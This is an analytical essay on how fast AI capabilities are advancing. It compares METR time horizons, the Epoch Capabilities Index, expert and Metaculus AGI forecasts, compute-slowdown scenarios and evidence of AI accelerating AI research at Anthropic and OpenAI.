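Newer models have stayed close to the fastest of these rates. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon is 2.9 doublings above that of Claude Opus 4.5, and Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, so each doubling took about 97 days.

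These numbers are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set gave little evidence of where its limit was. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

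The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the line steeper. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, so the latest figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

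### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure capability, draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. Its method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and steepness a, then finds the values that best reproduce the known results:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It also lets the index continue after models master the older benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, about 30 points more than OpenAI's o1-mini scored two years earlier.

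Growth in the index has sped up once, in April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, though it warns against relying on values from before 2023. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Growth in METR's horizon also accelerated in October 2024, but by a smaller amount, 40%.

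Neither record shows the continually rising rate that Kurzweil's law requires. Both look more like Nordhaus's computing data, with one jump to a faster pace. But two years is a short time to detect further acceleration, especially with measurements this noisy.

The two measures also describe much the same progress, even though one rises linearly and the other exponentially. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the index's rise of fourteen points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. Whether the progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the scale.

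### Forecasts from 2027 to 2116

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one milestone, the "automated coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

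Other forecasts combine many people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records, and published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Metaculus aggregates predictions from anyone who registers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts.

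| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Method | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Model using METR's horizon, plus judgement | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Same | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | "Intelligence explosion" | Judgement after new evidence | 2027 |
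| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Survey | 2047, if before 2100 |
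| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Same | Survey | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Survey | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Survey | 2116 |

Differing definitions of AGI explain some of the spread in forecasts. Metaculus forecasters expect AI to pass the harder set of tests four years after the easier one. In the AI Impacts survey, the dates for AI doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The surveyed researchers' answers apparently depended more on the wording of the question than on a settled view of the future, so the survey's dates should not be treated as very precise.

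Forecasts also depend on different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so a government could slow AI down by years without proving the forecast wrong.

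But differing definitions can't explain the largest gap. Matching the best experts at virtually every cognitive task is at least as demanding as beating 90th-percentile professionals. Yet *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the AI Futures Project's November update, treats even the expert-level milestone as a real possibility for 2027. The AI Futures Project and most of the surveyed experts disagree about the pace of progress itself.

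### From time horizons to programmers' speed

The AI Futures Project has changed its mind about what to extrapolate. It once called METR's graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By August 2026 it saw two serious problems with extrapolating from the graph. First, nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, forecasters disagree about how much the trend should bend upward, which can move the forecast date by years.

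Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If uplift is U, the simple version of the model assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially with doubling time T. The time until an automated coder is then

T × log2((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. If the doubling applies to the uplift above 1, that amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log2(19), or 21 months, and points to about May 2028. With a current uplift of 1.2, it would take 33 months. With an uplift of 2 that doubled every three and a half months, it would take 15 months.

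Nobody measures uplift well. METR's controlled study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought that result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, but may have been too optimistic. The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. All three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the uncertain inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

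### Do test results carry over to real work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, shifting goals and work whose quality is a matter of opinion. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the people it times are more like new hires who don't know the project.

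The trend extends beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth, but very different horizons, in areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. Tasks that require judgement are harder still for models. In the November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

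Naam argues that AI models' real time horizon is far shorter than the famous charts imply. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI, and finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's horizon are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October.

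OpenAI's figures support him more strongly at high reliability than at 50%. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Putting each pair of results into the time-horizon formula, with the logarithmic midpoint of each range as t, gives the following.

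| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The calculation is crude because each curve is based on two points, the 80% values lie far outside their range, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, it suggests that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

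At 50% success, the remaining gap is between 2.2 hours and a working week on METR's tests, which is about 18 times as long. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, which would partly explain the gap. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of about a factor of two.

Which horizon matters depends on how hard it is to check answers. If a program can test an answer immediately, a company can run an agent several times and keep an attempt that works, so a 50% success rate is valuable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, horizons on such software tasks would be years to decades, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. If a person has to read every answer to find mistakes, a 50% success rate may save little time. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests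 to monitor a training run, but only 25% of requests to write code for running models.

### Must growth in computing slow down?

Both measures rose while developers were increasing the computing used for training about fivefold a year, mostly by increasing budgets, which can't keep growing that fast. Power supplies and memory are also limiting how much computing they can buy. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

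One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. This training used a small part of computing budgets at first, so developers could increase it enormously without spending much more in total. Once it is a large part of the budget, further increases raise total spending substantially. The post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the horizon's growth would therefore return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

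If ten times as much training computing adds 15 points to Epoch's index, as Cunningham and colleagues found, then spending growth of 3.5 times a year adds roughly 8 points a year. Cheaper chips add about 2, and better algorithms about 7. These estimates are probably a little high, because they total 17 points and the index actually gained 14. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, the index would rise by only about 6 points a year, and the time horizon would double every ten months instead of every four.

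The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the horizon's growth should be proportional to the growth of computing. If budgets stopped growing and cheaper chips raised training computing by only 41% a year, the horizon would double about every nineteen months. Going from week-long to month-long tasks would take more than three years instead of about eight months.

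The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that computing will grow more slowly in later years. One of its forecasters gives this as a reason the project's range of possible dates extends so far into the future. But its members expect AI to have taken over much of AI research before the slowdown has much effect. The dispute about computing therefore depends on how much AI already speeds up its own development.

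### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is hard to interpret because it relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and published their findings in November.

Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training computing wasn't the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and put the overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times.

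Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Naam also attributes part of the rise to Anthropic catching up after starting behind its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. OpenAI's data fit this reading better than a general doubling of the pace. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's trend of 14.

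Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are much higher than the measured gains. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's scores were rising only about twice as fast. They may be overestimating, or experiments and computing may limit the benefit of faster staff. OpenAI researchers said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Yet the median respondent in a survey of 101 employees would rather have gone three months without 40% of their team than without the company's best coding agents.

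METR has also tested whether agents are cheaper than people at improving AI. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Each further 1% costs about $2,500 in human work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents beat people only on budgets of up to $3,300, and some models made no real progress. The best models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were older than the ones METR studied at Anthropic in the autumn.

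Tom Davidson's case for explosive economic growth depends on a similar loop. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. This seems right, since a single doubling of the pace at one company doesn't show whether another will follow.

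### The record so far

Surveyed experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2026 analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023, the median forecast for when machines could do every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Even Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, was too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the horizon reached about 40 hours in September.

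The boldest forecasters have erred in the other direction, though by less. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, and in August its team judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of its predictions failed, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder had been 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

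In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A forecast that moves this much within a year is very sensitive to new evidence, and the public can't see the most important part of the evidence behind this one.

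Extrapolation has so far predicted test scores better than experts have. That is some reason to trust it for next year's scores, but much less reason to trust it for the date of AGI, which also depends on reliability and judgement. Companies have published data on reliability and judgement for less than a year.

### What would slower hardware change?

A slower fall in chip prices would hardly affect the earliest forecasts. If price-performance stopped improving, Epoch's index would lose about 2 of its 14 points of yearly growth. If coding uplift slowed in proportion, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become about 25. METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to just over four. Disk prices would matter even less, because storage is a small part of training costs.

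Hardware matters far more to someone who expects AGI around 2050, because budgets can't grow severalfold a year for decades. If price-performance doubles every two years, a dollar will buy about 4,000 times as much computing in 2050 as in 2026. If chip prices instead fell as slowly as disk prices have since 2012, it would buy only about 28 times as much. The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts asked when AGI would arrive but not how, so we can't calculate how far such a slowdown would move their medians. Metaculus has the same limitation, but its forecasters can revise their predictions as soon as the trend in chip prices changes.
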